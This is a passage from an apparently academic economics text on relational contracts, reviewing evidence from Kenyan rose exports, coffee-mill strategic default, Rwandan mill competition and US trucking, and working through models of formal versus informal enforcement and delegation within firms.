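Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, applied this reasoning to customs records of all Kenyan rose exports from August 2004 to August 2008. They studied 189 direct relationships between 56 growers and 71 buyers. For each relationship and season, they identified the week when the roses traded would have fetched the most at auction. In about 40 percent of cases, this was the week of Valentine's Day, when prices and orders are high. In the average relationship, the peak week's roses were worth 3.8 times normal weekly revenue, so the future relationship had to be worth at least that much.

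This lower bound equals the true value only if the parties were trading as much as the constraint allowed. To test whether they were, Macchiavello and Morjaria used unexpected movements in auction prices. A price 10 percent higher than usual for one Valentine's week hardly changes the value of future trade, so parties at their limit would have to trade about 10 percent fewer roses that week. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimated that a 1 percent higher price went with 0.94 percent fewer roses, which is close to this prediction, but any fall between about 0.2 and 1.7 percent would fit the data. Growers who simply moved some roses to the auction when it paid more would also have sold fewer to their direct buyers.

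Relationships became more valuable with age, which Levin's stationary contracts do not predict. This is partly because the less valuable ones ended sooner. But even among relationships that lasted through all three seasons before 2008, doubling the number of past shipments was associated with a rise in value of about 50 percent. Buyers may have been learning which growers were reliable, or the parties may have built up know-how useful only with each other. To separate these explanations, Macchiavello and Morjaria studied an unanticipated crisis.

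### Choosing which buyers to serve

Ethnic violence broke out in parts of Kenya after a disputed presidential election in December 2007, a few weeks before Valentine's Day. Growers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. They could replace very few of them, so they had to choose which buyers to supply.

Growers in the affected regions protected their direct buyers. Their auction sales fell by about half, while their deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16 percent, even though the auction was paying more than most direct buyers. Growers who sold only to direct buyers also kept more of their workers than those who sold only at auction, once Macchiavello and Morjaria allowed for differences between the firms and their locations. Growers could improve their chances of delivering by hiring guards or setting up camps for threatened workers.

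Growers' deliveries to direct buyers rose with the age of the relationship and then fell, peaking at about 500 past shipments. The estimates imply that a grower delivered more to a buyer at that peak than to a new one, by about half a normal week's volume. This difference had disappeared at 1,000 past shipments. There was no such pattern in the regions without violence.

Learning can explain both the rise and the fall. Suppose a buyer starts with confidence θ₀ that a grower is reliable, and an unreliable grower fails to deliver with probability λ each period. After τ deliveries in a row, the buyer's confidence is

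θ_τ = θ₀/[θ₀ + (1 − θ₀)(1 − λ)^τ].

Let θ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, and suppose that during the violence a reliable grower delivers with probability 0.8 and an unreliable one with probability 0.72.

| Past deliveries | Buyer's confidence before the violence | Confidence after a missed delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | 74% | 67% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.3% |

A grower has the most reason to make an expensive effort to deliver in a crisis if the relationship is already valuable but the buyer still has doubts about the grower's reliability. A new relationship is not yet valuable enough to justify that effort. After 50 deliveries, the buyer learns almost nothing from one failure during a crisis, so the grower has little reason to make the effort.

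Insurance is a rival explanation. A buyer and a grower may have an understanding that the buyer will accept smaller deliveries in bad times. In that case, growers should have had the most leeway in their most valuable relationships, yet deliveries rose with the age of the relationship, up to 500 shipments. Buyers also did not raise prices to help growers. However, about a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions were past that peak, and their pattern fits insurance or goodwill as well as it fits learning. Macchiavello and Morjaria acknowledge that insurance is hard to rule out because they could not observe earlier shocks.

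Switching costs could also explain why growers worried less about their oldest buyers. Buyers who have found growers they trust do not want to search for untested ones, according to an American Economic Association article about the study. In the theory, this inconvenience adds to a relationship's value because it makes the outside option worse. It also gives buyers a reason to overlook a missed delivery, but they did not overlook all of them. In the affected regions, 17 percent of relationships did not survive into the next season, about twice the share elsewhere, and relationships with better deliveries during the violence were more likely to last.

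### Coffee mills that could have delivered

The rose records never show a broken promise directly, and a grower who failed to deliver may have had no choice. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (2019), Blouin and Macchiavello tried to separate firms that could not deliver from firms that chose not to, using a lender's files on 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before each harvest, a mill agreed to sell coffee to a foreign buyer at a later date, and the lender advanced money based on that agreement. The mill used the loan to buy coffee cherries from farmers. Once the coffee arrived, the buyer repaid the lender directly.

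Some of these agreements fixed the price in advance, while others tied it to the world price on delivery. If the world price unexpectedly rises from 100 to 150, a mill that has agreed to sell at 100 can gain 50 by selling to someone else. A mill with an indexed price gains nothing by doing so, because its original buyer will also pay more. To measure the surprise, Blouin and Macchiavello divided the market price at delivery by the price expected in futures markets when the parties signed.

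When the world price was 10 percent higher than expected, defaults on fixed-price contracts rose by about 3 percentage points, while defaults on indexed contracts hardly changed. But this comparison does not prove that mills were cheating, since a higher world price also makes cherries more expensive and could leave a mill with a fixed-price contract unable to afford them.

Blouin and Macchiavello looked at weekly price jumps of at least 3 percent after the harvest, when mills had already paid their farmers. They compared contracts due in the two weeks before a jump with those due in the two weeks after.

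| Contract and timing of the price jump | Default rate if due before | Default rate if due after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, after harvest | 5.5% | 19.8% |
| Indexed price, after harvest | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Fixed price, during harvest | 9.1% | 13.5% |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant, and it comes from just 123 contracts. It is still strong evidence of deliberate default, because a price rise after the harvest could only make a mill's coffee more profitable to sell. Combining this test with the broader comparison, Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that between 42 and 59 percent of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic.

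The lender knew whether it had been repaid but not whether the coffee had reached the original buyer, so the main measure of default covers loans that were unpaid or more than 90 days late. The pattern was the same when Blouin and Macchiavello also counted loans repaid by the mill itself or by a different buyer, which can mean that the mill sold the coffee elsewhere.

Nearly all the defaulting mills were still operating years later, so bankruptcy does not explain the defaults. But the lender was less likely to lend to them again, especially if they had defaulted on a fixed-price contract after an unexpected price rise.

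Firms choose their contracts with these risks in mind, so default rates alone are misleading. A fixed price protects a mill against a fall in the market, but a buyer will offer one only to a mill that has a valuable relationship to lose. Mills that buyers trust less get indexed contracts, which avoid strategic default but leave the mill with the price risk. Strategic default therefore shows up in fairly strong relationships, and default rates do not capture the price risk that mills bear in weaker ones. Using a model of these choices, Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the average mill would produce about 16 percent more if contracts were perfectly enforceable. They estimate the value of a relationship at 44 percent of the contract's value for the median contract and 158 percent on average. These estimates depend much more on the model than the evidence of strategic default does.

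The parties had formal contracts, but enforcing them against a mill abroad was almost impossible. Yet mills defaulted on only 14.5 percent of fixed-price contracts when the price had risen more than expected. The prospect of future trade could explain why most mills kept their promises, but so could a sense of obligation. Blouin and Macchiavello allow for this by letting the losses from default include moral costs. A large estimated value therefore shows that a mill had much to lose by defaulting, but not that the loss would consist only of future business.

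Courts also had an indirect role. Buyers did not default when prices fell, although they could have bought coffee more cheaply elsewhere. They had usually hedged their purchases in the futures market, and refusing a delivery could have left them unable to meet other obligations that a court would enforce.

### More mills, less cooperation

A new competitor can undermine cooperation by improving outside options, which weakens promises, and by reducing the profits that make an existing relationship worth protecting. In *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020) tested this with a survey of mills and the farmers who supplied them. Many mills provided inputs and loans before the harvest, bought coffee cherries on credit during it and helped farmers in other ways afterwards. None of these promises was legally enforceable, so a farmer could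 take a loan and sell the crop to another mill, and a mill could take cherries on credit and fail to pay.

Investors may prefer areas where existing mills treat farmers badly, so comparing places with many mills to places with few would be misleading. In the early 2000s, engineers drew up criteria for good mill sites, but nobody had the map data to apply them. Macchiavello and Morjaria assembled the data and compared mills with equally suitable land within 5 kilometres but different amounts of suitable land between 5 and 10 kilometres away. Mills with more suitable land in that outer ring had more competitors, for reasons that should have had little to do with their own farmers.

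One additional competitor within 10 kilometres reduced an index of these cooperative practices by 0.28 standard deviations. Practices before, during and after the harvest all declined by similar amounts. Mills processed less coffee at a higher cost, and farmers processed more of it at home, cleaning the cherries with rocks and drying them on mats. Home-processed coffee sells for less, so farmers' revenue fell by about 8 percent.

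The evidence supported both parts of the theory. Mills and farmers cooperated less when the farmer lived closer to a competing mill and could switch more easily. They also cooperated less when the mill faced more competition from mills the farmer could not reach, which suggests that lower profits mattered too. The total amount of coffee sold to mills fell, which would not have happened if the new mill had merely taken business from its neighbours.

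The comparison assumes that land in the outer ring affects farmers only through competition. Macchiavello and Morjaria found no link between that land and farmers' access to other markets, jobs or financial services, which makes the assumption more plausible. The average mill in the study already had six competitors, so the results do not imply that farmers would be better off with a single buyer. The researchers' VoxDev article, *The dangers of emerging-market competition*, suggests that their warning should apply to other emerging economies where trade depends on relational contracts.

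The Rwandan result may not apply everywhere. In the German car industry, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues found that more trust between manufacturers and suppliers was associated with more competition among suppliers, possibly because a manufacturer that expects to keep buying for many years can risk making its suppliers compete. That finding is a correlation, whereas the Rwandan comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of competition.

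### American truckers who may refuse a load

Kenyan growers and coffee mills had few alternatives to informal enforcement. American trucking companies operate under a much stronger legal system, but in most of their contracts the important promise, to accept loads, is unenforceable. *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry* (Harris and Nguyen, 2025) studies relationships between shippers, who need goods moved, and carriers, who move them. A contract fixes the price of a load on a particular route, but when spot market prices are high, the carrier can refuse the load and work for someone else.

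The shipper disciplines carriers mainly by ranking them. A computer system offers each load to the top-ranked carrier first and goes down the list until one accepts. In one example, the first carrier charged $1,230 and the second $1,327, so a refusal by the first would cost the shipper $97 if the second accepted. A carrier that refuses too often may lose its rank and the work that comes with it.

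In a 2023 manuscript of the article, Harris and Nguyen report that carriers became 10 to 18 percentage points less likely to accept a load once they learned that their contract was about to end. They studied occasions when shippers put many routes out to bid at once, because a contract that ended then was unlikely to have ended over a particular carrier's conduct. The decline resembles the fall in effort near the end of the Zurich market, but here the participants were professional firms hauling real freight.

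For a large carrier with its own trucks, refusing one load could shorten the expected relationship by up to five loads, from an average of about 64. If each contract load earns the carrier $50 more than its alternatives, losing five loads would cost it about $250, so it should accept at the contract price unless the spot market pays over $250 more. Harris and Nguyen also found that doubling the volume of work on a route made large carriers 6.2 percentage points more likely to accept a load. This fits the relational account, because a carrier with more future work on a route loses more if the relationship ends early.

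Shippers did not use all their leverage. When a large carrier refused loads on one route, the shipper punished it mainly on that route, even if the carrier also worked for the shipper elsewhere. The drop in acceptance near the end of a contract suggests carriers did not expect good conduct to help them much in the next round of bidding. The parties therefore seem to fall short of the best agreement available to them.

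Harris and Nguyen cite a 2020 study by Angi Acocella and colleagues, who used the same data and found that shippers who kept paying high rates when trucks were plentiful did not have more loads accepted when trucks later became scarce. Carriers who cared about fairness would be expected to return such a favour, but they may have seen the high rates as a normal price. A study described in FreightWaves' *Great expectations or paper rates?* also found that high spot prices drew carriers away from long-standing customers. Whatever carriers thought of the high rates, their conduct depended heavily on what they could earn elsewhere.

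A shipper may instead demote a carrier because it has learned from the carrier's refusals that the carrier is unsuited to the route. Harris and Nguyen argue that learning cannot be the only explanation, partly because demotions tend to be permanent. For small carriers, however, they think learning combined with adjustments to truck schedules could explain the pattern.

A companion paper, *Long-Term Relationships and the Spot Market* (Harris and Nguyen 2023), estimated what these relationships are worth. A carrier that values a relationship highly keeps accepting loads until spot prices are well above the contract price, so the spot price at which it starts refusing shows how much it gains from the relationship. Harris and Nguyen combined this information with carriers' bids for the contracts and estimated that a completed load is worth 58 percent more to the shipper, and 10 percent more to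 the carrier, than a spot transaction.

Even so, the relationships achieved only 44 percent of the surplus that ideal contracts would produce, partly because carriers refused loads when spot prices were high. Contracts that followed the spot price would remove that temptation and raise the gains within relationships by 11 to 28 percent. But they would leave fewer loads and trucks on the spot market, making it harder for everyone else to find a match. Harris and Nguyen estimate that this harm would roughly cancel the gains except in periods of high demand.

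### How far the results carry

The trucking evidence shows that the prospect of future work can matter even where courts function well. Macchiavello and Morjaria describe similar findings from other American industries. After the 2008 financial crisis, major airlines were less likely to keep outsourcing a route to a regional partner if the overall relationship had lost value. In California, highway contractors bid more aggressively when the authorities had announced more future projects.

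In rural India, by contrast, neighbouring farmers who could have traded water repeatedly often failed to do so, and lost a lot of output as a result. Most of the studies in the review also begin with firms that already have a relationship, so they leave out promising relationships that ended quickly or never formed. In Ethiopia, domestic flower exporters were 30 percentage points more likely than foreign-owned ones to lose a direct buyer within the first three shipments, but equally likely to keep one after that. The researchers think the domestic firms may have been less clear about what the relationship required. Hadfield and Bozovic's innovative firms used written contracts to solve that problem.

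Norms can also have a large effect. In an experiment in 183 Indian labour markets, fewer than 2 percent of workers accepted a job below the usual wage when other workers could find out, compared with 26 percent when they could not. Workers were willing to pay to punish people who undercut the wage. Fear of the community's reaction therefore seems to have supported the norm, and a model based only on the worker's future with one employer would leave out that fear.

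Employment itself is the largest gap in this evidence. Macchiavello and Morjaria acknowledge that temptations are harder to measure inside a firm, because there is usually no market price for the help or care that an employee withholds. The studies of roses, coffee and freight make it more plausible that the value of future work limits discretionary bonuses, but none of them tests this.

Better data would record what each party promised as well as what it did. An online marketplace for freight or farm produce could collect these records and tell randomly chosen pairs of firms, before they agree on terms, that they will not be able to trade with each other after a certain date. It could also give randomly chosen pairs access to fast, binding arbitration, and let other traders see how some pairs behave. Unexpected price changes would vary how much firms stand to gain by breaking their promises.

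If firms keep their promises mainly to protect future trade, pairs of firms with a known end date should promise less from the start, and break more promises when prices jump, than pairs without one. Arbitration should reduce that difference if courts can substitute for future business. If firms keep their promises mainly because of norms within the trade, making conduct visible to others should matter more than the end date. If firms keep costly promises on the last day, with no arbitrator and nobody watching, neither future business nor fear of punishment can explain it.

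## Do enforceable terms support or weaken informal promises?

Many agreements combine terms that a court would enforce with promises that it would not, as Lincoln Electric does with piece rates and discretionary bonuses. Enforceable terms can reduce what a party gains by breaking an informal promise, so the parties can sustain such promises even when their relationship is less valuable. But enforceable terms also give the parties an alternative if trust breaks down, so they lose less by breaking their promises.

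### Combining a measure with a judgement

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies a firm that can reward an agent in two ways. The firm can use a formal contract to tie pay to an objective measure, such as the number of orders, that imperfectly reflects the agent's contribution. It can also promise a bonus for the contribution itself, which both can observe but neither can prove in court. If the firm breaks that promise, the agent never trusts its promises again, but the two can still use the formal contract.

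Suppose success is worth 20 to the firm, and an agent who chooses a success probability of a bears an effort cost of 20a². Surplus is highest when a is one half, at 5 per period. The objective measure responds too strongly to effort in half of all periods and too weakly in the rest, and the agent knows which kind of period it is. If the measure does not respond at all in the weak periods, paying for measured results produces efficient effort half the time and none otherwise, for an average surplus of 2.5. A better measure is one whose response to effort varies less between periods.

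Suppose the parties' outside options add up to 3 and the discount factor δ is 8/9, so a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 8 today.

| Surplus from the measure alone | Largest credible discretionary bonus | Surplus from the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| No measure available | None | 3.0 (they separate) |
| 2.5 | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| 3.0 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| 3.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| 3.75 | None | 3.75 |
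| 4.5 | None | 4.5 |

Without a measure, the parties cannot cooperate. For example, a bonus of 15 would bring the surplus to about 4.7, but the future relationship would then be worth only 13.5 more than separating, so the firm would withhold the bonus. Adding a poor measure makes cooperation possible, even though the measure alone yields less than the outside options. Some of the incentive then comes from pay that the firm cannot withhold, and the relationship becomes valuable enough to support a discretionary bonus as well.

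Once a formal contract based on the measure alone yields more than 3, a firm that breaks its promise keeps the agent under that contract. It loses only the extra value of the combined contract, which shrinks as the measure improves. When the formal contract yields 3.75, no discretionary bonus is credible, and the parties are worse off than with a much poorer measure. Baker and colleagues showed that good enough formal contracts can rule out every informal one, including some that would have been fully efficient.

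### Which tasks a court can enforce

Schmidt and Schnitzer (1995), in *The interaction of explicit and implicit contracts*, found that when a court becomes able to enforce more of the agent's actions, the parties may be able to sustain either more or fewer actions than before.

Suppose a buyer wants goods that are well made and delivered on time. On-time delivery costs the supplier 2 per period and quality costs 6, and each is worth 8 to the buyer. Both parties' outside options are zero. The buyer has to use a discretionary bonus to reward whatever the court cannot enforce.

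| What the court can enforce | Bonus the buyer must promise | Surplus lost if trust breaks down | Lowest δ that sustains both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Quality | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Punctuality | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |

Enforcing quality removes most of the temptation to break a promise and leaves most of the relationship's value at risk if one is broken. Enforcing punctuality leaves most of the temptation in place and removes most of the value at risk. Omitting punctuality from the contract doesn't avoid this harm, because both parties know they could still add it after a broken promise.

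### Deliberately vague terms

Leaving out an enforceable term can sometimes help, however. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston argued in 1998 that when a court cannot verify some aspects of performance, the parties may do best to leave other, verifiable aspects open. They called this strategic ambiguity. It gives the parties room to reward or punish each other, so it can make sense even when writing a term costs nothing.

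Suppose careful work this year costs a supplier 3, and next year's order will earn the supplier 6 if it is large and 2 if it is small. A contract that guarantees the large order gives the supplier no reason to take care. If the contract leaves the quantity open and both sides expect a large order only after careful work, the supplier can gain 4 by spending 3. This requires both sides to be willing to follow through, which they will be if, for instance, the supplier prepares only enough capacity for the order it expects and the buyer can order no more than that. But a buyer with this freedom may also order less for selfish reasons.

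### A larger bonus with a weaker threat

In an example from Watson, a formal bonus reduces the temptation to cheat but weakens the punishment for cheating by more. A worker can choose one of three projects or do nothing. The manager sees the choice, but a court can verify only a signal that is more likely after some projects than others. The formal contract pays a bonus when the signal appears.

| Project | Worker's cost | Manager's revenue | Joint gain | Chance of signal | Worker's payoff, bonus of 4 | Worker's payoff, bonus of 28 |
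|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 1/2 | −9 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 6 | 1 | −18 | 6 |

Project 1 is the most valuable, but no bonus would make the worker choose it in a single period. The worker prefers project 2 to project 1 if the bonus is below 40, and project 3 to project 1 if it is above 22. A bonus of 28 comes closest to making the worker choose project 1, because the worker then gains only 3 by abandoning it, compared with 9 under a bonus of 4.

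If the parties meet repeatedly under the same formal bonus, the manager can reward project 1 with extra money later. With a bonus of 4, a worker who has lost the manager's trust earns 0 per period, while a trusted worker can earn as much as the whole joint gain of 8. The worker will choose project 1 if

8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 9/17, which is about 0.53.

With a bonus of 28, the worker can always earn 6 from project 2 or 3, so trust is worth at most 2 more per period. The condition becomes

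2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 3/5.

The smaller bonus therefore sustains the best project at lower patience, although it leaves three times the temptation.

### The worker's bargaining power

These thresholds assume that a worker who has earned a reward can receive the whole joint gain. Watson also considers parties who bargain at the start of every period, with the worker receiving a share π of whatever an agreement adds. When the reward is due, the manager can refuse to pay it. The worker can then refuse to work, which puts the gain of 8 at risk, and settle for 8π. Under the bonus of 4, the threshold rises to

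δ ≥ 9/(9 + 8π).

With equal bargaining power, δ must be at least 0.69 for the worker to choose project 1. A worker with no bargaining power will never choose it, however patient both parties are, because the manager can always avoid paying the reward. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, by contrast, who receives the surplus makes no difference.

The parties can do better with a formal contract that sets a bonus of 28 for the current period and 4 for every later one. Each period, they agree to raise the bonus to 28 for that period only. The worker's current temptation is then 3, while future bargaining starts from the bonus of 4. After good conduct, both expect no work if they fail to agree, so they bargain over a gain of 8. After bad conduct, they expect project 2 if they fail to agree, so an agreement adds only 2. The worker's share differs by 6π between the two cases, which gives a threshold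 of 3/(3 + 6π).

| Worker's share π | Bonus always 4 | Bonus always 28 | 28 now, 4 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

### Strict terms that never take effect

Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, proved that the best contract in many relationships sets special terms for the current period and constant terms for all later periods. The parties renegotiate back to the same contract each time. The result holds when no outcome is verifiable, or when a court can enforce any payment between the parties that depends on verifiable outcomes.

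In the main example, a worker's effort costs 25 and is worth 100 to the manager, and a monitoring system that catches shirking with probability μ costs 75μ per period. The parties have equal bargaining power, and the discount factor δ is 0.75. If they must choose one level of monitoring forever, they need a 53 percent chance of catching a shirker, which costs 40 and leaves a joint gain of 35. If they can write a contract that prescribes complete monitoring in all later periods, a 22 percent chance is enough today, and the joint gain is 58.

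The threat of complete monitoring improves incentives because it weakens the bargaining position of a worker who has been caught. Under weak monitoring, the employer would have to pay even that worker generously to get them to work. The parties never use complete monitoring as long as they keep reaching agreement. Watson and colleagues suggest that this may be why many organizations have strict rules about attendance and procedure that managers routinely let employees bend.

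In Watson and colleagues' model, stronger enforcement never reduces the joint gain. This contradicts Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's result because the two models differ on what happens after a broken promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy assume the parties can negotiate a new formal contract but never trust each other again. Watson and colleagues let them renegotiate their informal understanding too, and consider it more realistic that people who can renegotiate a formal contract can also do this. But the lasting demotions of American trucking companies and the wasteful punishments in laboratory experiments suggest that trust does not always recover easily.

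Formal terms should help most where a broken promise would end the relationship anyway, because they reduce the temptation to break promises without softening the punishment for doing so. They can also help by defining what counts as a breach, as they did for the innovative firms Hadfield and Bozovic studied. They should do the most harm where, after a broken promise, the parties could not rebuild trust but could still profit from the formal contract alone.

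### Evidence from firms

Gil and Zanarone (2014), in *Testing for the Interaction of Formal and Informal Contracts*, derived nine predictions from a general model and looked for studies that tested them. They found supporting evidence for seven. The other two are that cheaper formal contracts should improve performance if a breach ends the relationship, but could improve or worsen it if the parties would continue under a formal contract.

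The closest evidence comes from Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff's 2002 survey of firms in formerly communist countries. Suppliers gave customers more trade credit when they believed courts enforced contracts, but this link was weaker when the customer depended on a single supplier. Gil and Zanarone note that this fits the theory only if those customers and suppliers were more likely to keep trading after a breach, which the data cannot show. They suggest studying how the effect of court quality changes when a law makes relationships harder to end, as some franchise laws do.

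Kenneth Corts and Jasjit Singh used data on 1,476 offshore drilling projects to examine whether experienced partners use more or less formal contracting. Oil companies could pay a driller a fixed price, which encourages cost-cutting but is expensive to renegotiate, or a daily rate. The companies used fixed prices less often with drillers they had worked with before. To reduce the bias from companies choosing their own drillers, Corts and Singh used the locations of drilling rigs, which are expensive to move. They concluded that trust and formal incentives were substitutes. However, a daily rate is also a formal contract, so trust may have changed the kind of contract the parties wanted without reducing their need for one.

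Michael Ryall and Rachelle Sampson found in 2009 that technology development contracts between long-time partners were more detailed. Watson and colleagues cite that study, along with Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger's 2002 work on outsourced information services, as evidence that formal and informal enforcement complement each other. But these correlations could also arise because partners learn from earlier projects what a contract should cover, or because they save their most complicated projects for firms they know. The drilling and technology studies measure different things, the type of payment and the amount of detail, so their results can both be right. Gil and Zanarone point out that the general theory does not predict whether patient partners will write longer or shorter contracts.

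Contract terms that make little sense on their own are better evidence that firms use formal contracts to support informal promises. In 2002, a European Union regulation stopped car manufacturers from giving dealers exclusive territories. More competition between dealers should have made retail price ceilings less necessary, but Giorgio Zanarone found that Italian dealership contracts began to include them. His interviews suggested that manufacturers planned to preserve the territories informally. A dealer who broke that understanding could overcharge local customers and still meet the sales quota by selling in other dealers' territories. A price ceiling made this less profitable.

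Ricard Gil's study of a Spanish cinema company and 22 film distributors also found that formal and informal terms worked together. The cinema collected the ticket money first, so it had the most to gain from breaking a promise when a film was popular. Films that had done well in the United States were more likely to have a formal revenue-sharing contract. Even then, a distributor might pay the cinema extra after the film's run, though the contract didn't require it.

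### Leaving out a term that costs nothing

*Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2014) reports an experiment at Purdue University that tested whether people would choose vague contracts when precise ones were free. The 170 participants acted as buyers and sellers of a good whose quality q ranged from 1 to 15. Quality was worth 12q to the buyer and cost the seller q²/2, so the efficient level was 12. If a pair made no deal, each person received 15.

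A buyer could offer a binding contract, which the computer enforced, or a discretionary one with a promised bonus. In some sessions, the computer could enforce any level of quality. In others, it could enforce only quality levels 1 and 5, like a court that can tell whether a product is defective but not how good it is. After each period, the same pair continued with probability 0.8 or 0.5.

| Enforceable quality | Chance of continuing | Share of binding contracts | Average quality, binding | Average quality, discretionary |
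|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 0.8 | 81% | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.8 | 35% | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 54% | About 5 | About the same |

When the binding contract guaranteed a quality of only 5 and the relationship was likely to continue, most buyers chose a discretionary contract in the hope of higher quality. On average they received it, but 15 percent of sellers under discretionary contracts delivered the minimum. When the chance of continuing was 0.5, more than a third delivered the minimum, and discretionary contracts produced no higher quality than binding ones.

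If the promised bonus was more than the future relationship was worth to the buyer, sellers were about 40 percentage points more likely to reject the offer, and buyers were 24 points more likely to break their word. Erkal and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Randolph Sloof and Joep Sonnemans, with a very different design, in which weaker formal contracts also supported stronger informal ones.

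The harm that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy described could also occur under the parameters of the Purdue experiment. With a continuation probability of 0.5, one unit of surplus in every future period is worth one unit today. If the computer could enforce nothing, a pair could in theory sustain a quality of 8. The seller would need a bonus of about 31 for the extra effort, and the joint payoff of 64 would be 34 more than the outside options. But when the computer can enforce a quality of 5, the pair can fall back on a joint payoff of 47.5. Breaking the promise then loses them only 16.5 in future surplus, which is less than the bonus, so they can no longer sustain a quality of 8.

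The experiment had no sessions without enforcement, so it could not test this prediction. Adding such sessions would also help decide between the two theories of what follows a broken promise. If pairs earned more without enforcement than with a guarantee of 5, the guarantee must have undermined their informal agreements. Watson, Miller and Olsen's theory implies that this should not happen among people who can renegotiate both the contract and their understanding of it.

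## Incentives for agents who make decisions

Most of the agents described so far choose how hard to work, but many people are employed mainly for their judgement. A division manager may know better than head office which investments will pay off, but may also want a larger division than the owners would choose. Head office sees what the manager recommends but not what else was available, and the manager's salary is often fixed. If the two dealt with each other only once, head office could do little more than decide which options to allow. In a continuing relationship, it can also make the manager's later freedom depend on earlier choices, by widening the manager's discretion, setting a budget of approvals to cover many decisions, or taking authority back.

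### Authority on loan

A boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and no court will stop a firm from cancelling its own manager's project. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) conclude that delegation within a firm is a promise not to interfere, and they describe delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned". Delegation lasts only while the boss prefers keeping the promise to breaking it.

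Suppose a manager can search for one project a year at a personal cost of 2. Half of the projects bring the firm 10 and the other half lose it 4, while the manager gains 3 from any project that goes ahead. If the boss blocks the bad projects, the manager expects to gain only 1.5 from searching and so does not search. If the boss approves every project, the manager searches and the firm earns 3 a year on average. But when a project is bad, the boss can save 4 by blocking it. The boss will keep a promise to approve every project only if the expected future profit from keeping it, 3δ/(1 − δ), is at least 4, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.57.

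If the boss cannot tell good projects from bad ones before approving them, the boss is not tempted to block any, because the average project is worth 3. Delegation then works at any δ, so an impatient boss can do worse by being better informed. Baker and colleagues found that two information structures led to different decisions, partly because the boss's temptation to break the promise differed between them.

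### Spending limits

*Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) examines how far a boss can credibly refrain from overruling agents. In the model, a boss deals with a new agent each period, so only the boss has future dealings to protect. The agent knows how large an investment should be and recommends a size. The boss then decides, and everyone learns what the right size was. A boss who breaks the understanding about when to overrule agents loses the trust of later agents, who then give only vague advice. A draft of the paper (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) sets out the model at length.

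Suppose the best investment for the firm is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and the agent always wants to invest 10 more than that. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and the best one.

| Arrangement | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|
| Boss decides without advice | 833 |
| Boss hears advice but makes no promises | 308 |
| Agent decides freely | 100 |
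| Agent decides, up to a limit of 90 | 87 |

Without promises, the agent can credibly reveal only whether the best investment is above or below 30, because the boss would use anything more precise to cut the request. Under the spending limit, the boss accepts overspending of 10 on most projects in return for accurate information. If the boss overruled the agent, he would gain 100 once but lose about 222 in every later period, so the limit is credible if his discount factor δ is at least 0.31. The same limit then applies in every period, and a more patient boss would not change it.

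A boss too impatient to keep this promise does best to offer a short menu of investment sizes. For example, a dean might let a department hire either two junior professors or one senior professor, but not three junior ones. If the agent's bias is large and the best investment is usually small, the boss may do best to ignore the agent altogether.

Alonso and Matouschek cite studies of capital budgeting in which lower-level managers decided on small investments and their superiors decided on large ones. This fits the model, but a boss who could make binding promises would often choose the same limits, so finding these limits in practice doesn't show that trust sustains them. A better test would be whether firms replace spending limits with short menus when the owners expect to sell soon.

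### Three approvals for ten projects

A spending limit applies to each decision separately. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives conditions under which a principal should instead link all decisions through a single budget. A quota is a simple way to do this.

Suppose a manager reviews ten projects at once. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and each costs head office 7. The manager benefits from the value but doesn't bear the cost, so they would approve all ten, and head office would lose 20 on average. If the manager may approve only three, approving a poor project means giving up a better one. The manager therefore picks the best three, which are worth about 8.2 each on average, and head office gains about 3.5. If head office knew the values itself, it would approve only projects worth more than 7 and gain 4.5 on average.

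The quota therefore achieves 79 percent of what would be possible with full knowledge. With 30 approvals for 100 projects, it would achieve 98 percent, because the share of good projects varies less in a large batch. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that quotas approach the best possible outcome as the number of linked decisions grows. Alexander Frankel found in 2016 that a quota adjusted for discounting is exactly optimal when the agent knows their own costs from the start and each period's news matters only to the principal.

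Head office needs to observe only the number of approvals, but it must be able to commit to the quota. If the quota is three, it has to refuse a fourth project even if it is excellent and accept a third even if it is poor. The manager must also rank projects in roughly the same order as head office. A manager who prefers projects that add staff to the division will use all three approvals on those.

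Quotas work less well when projects arrive one at a time. The table shows the lowest value at which a manager who wants the highest possible total will approve a project.

| Approvals left | 6 projects still to come | 3 still to come | 1 still to come | Last project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

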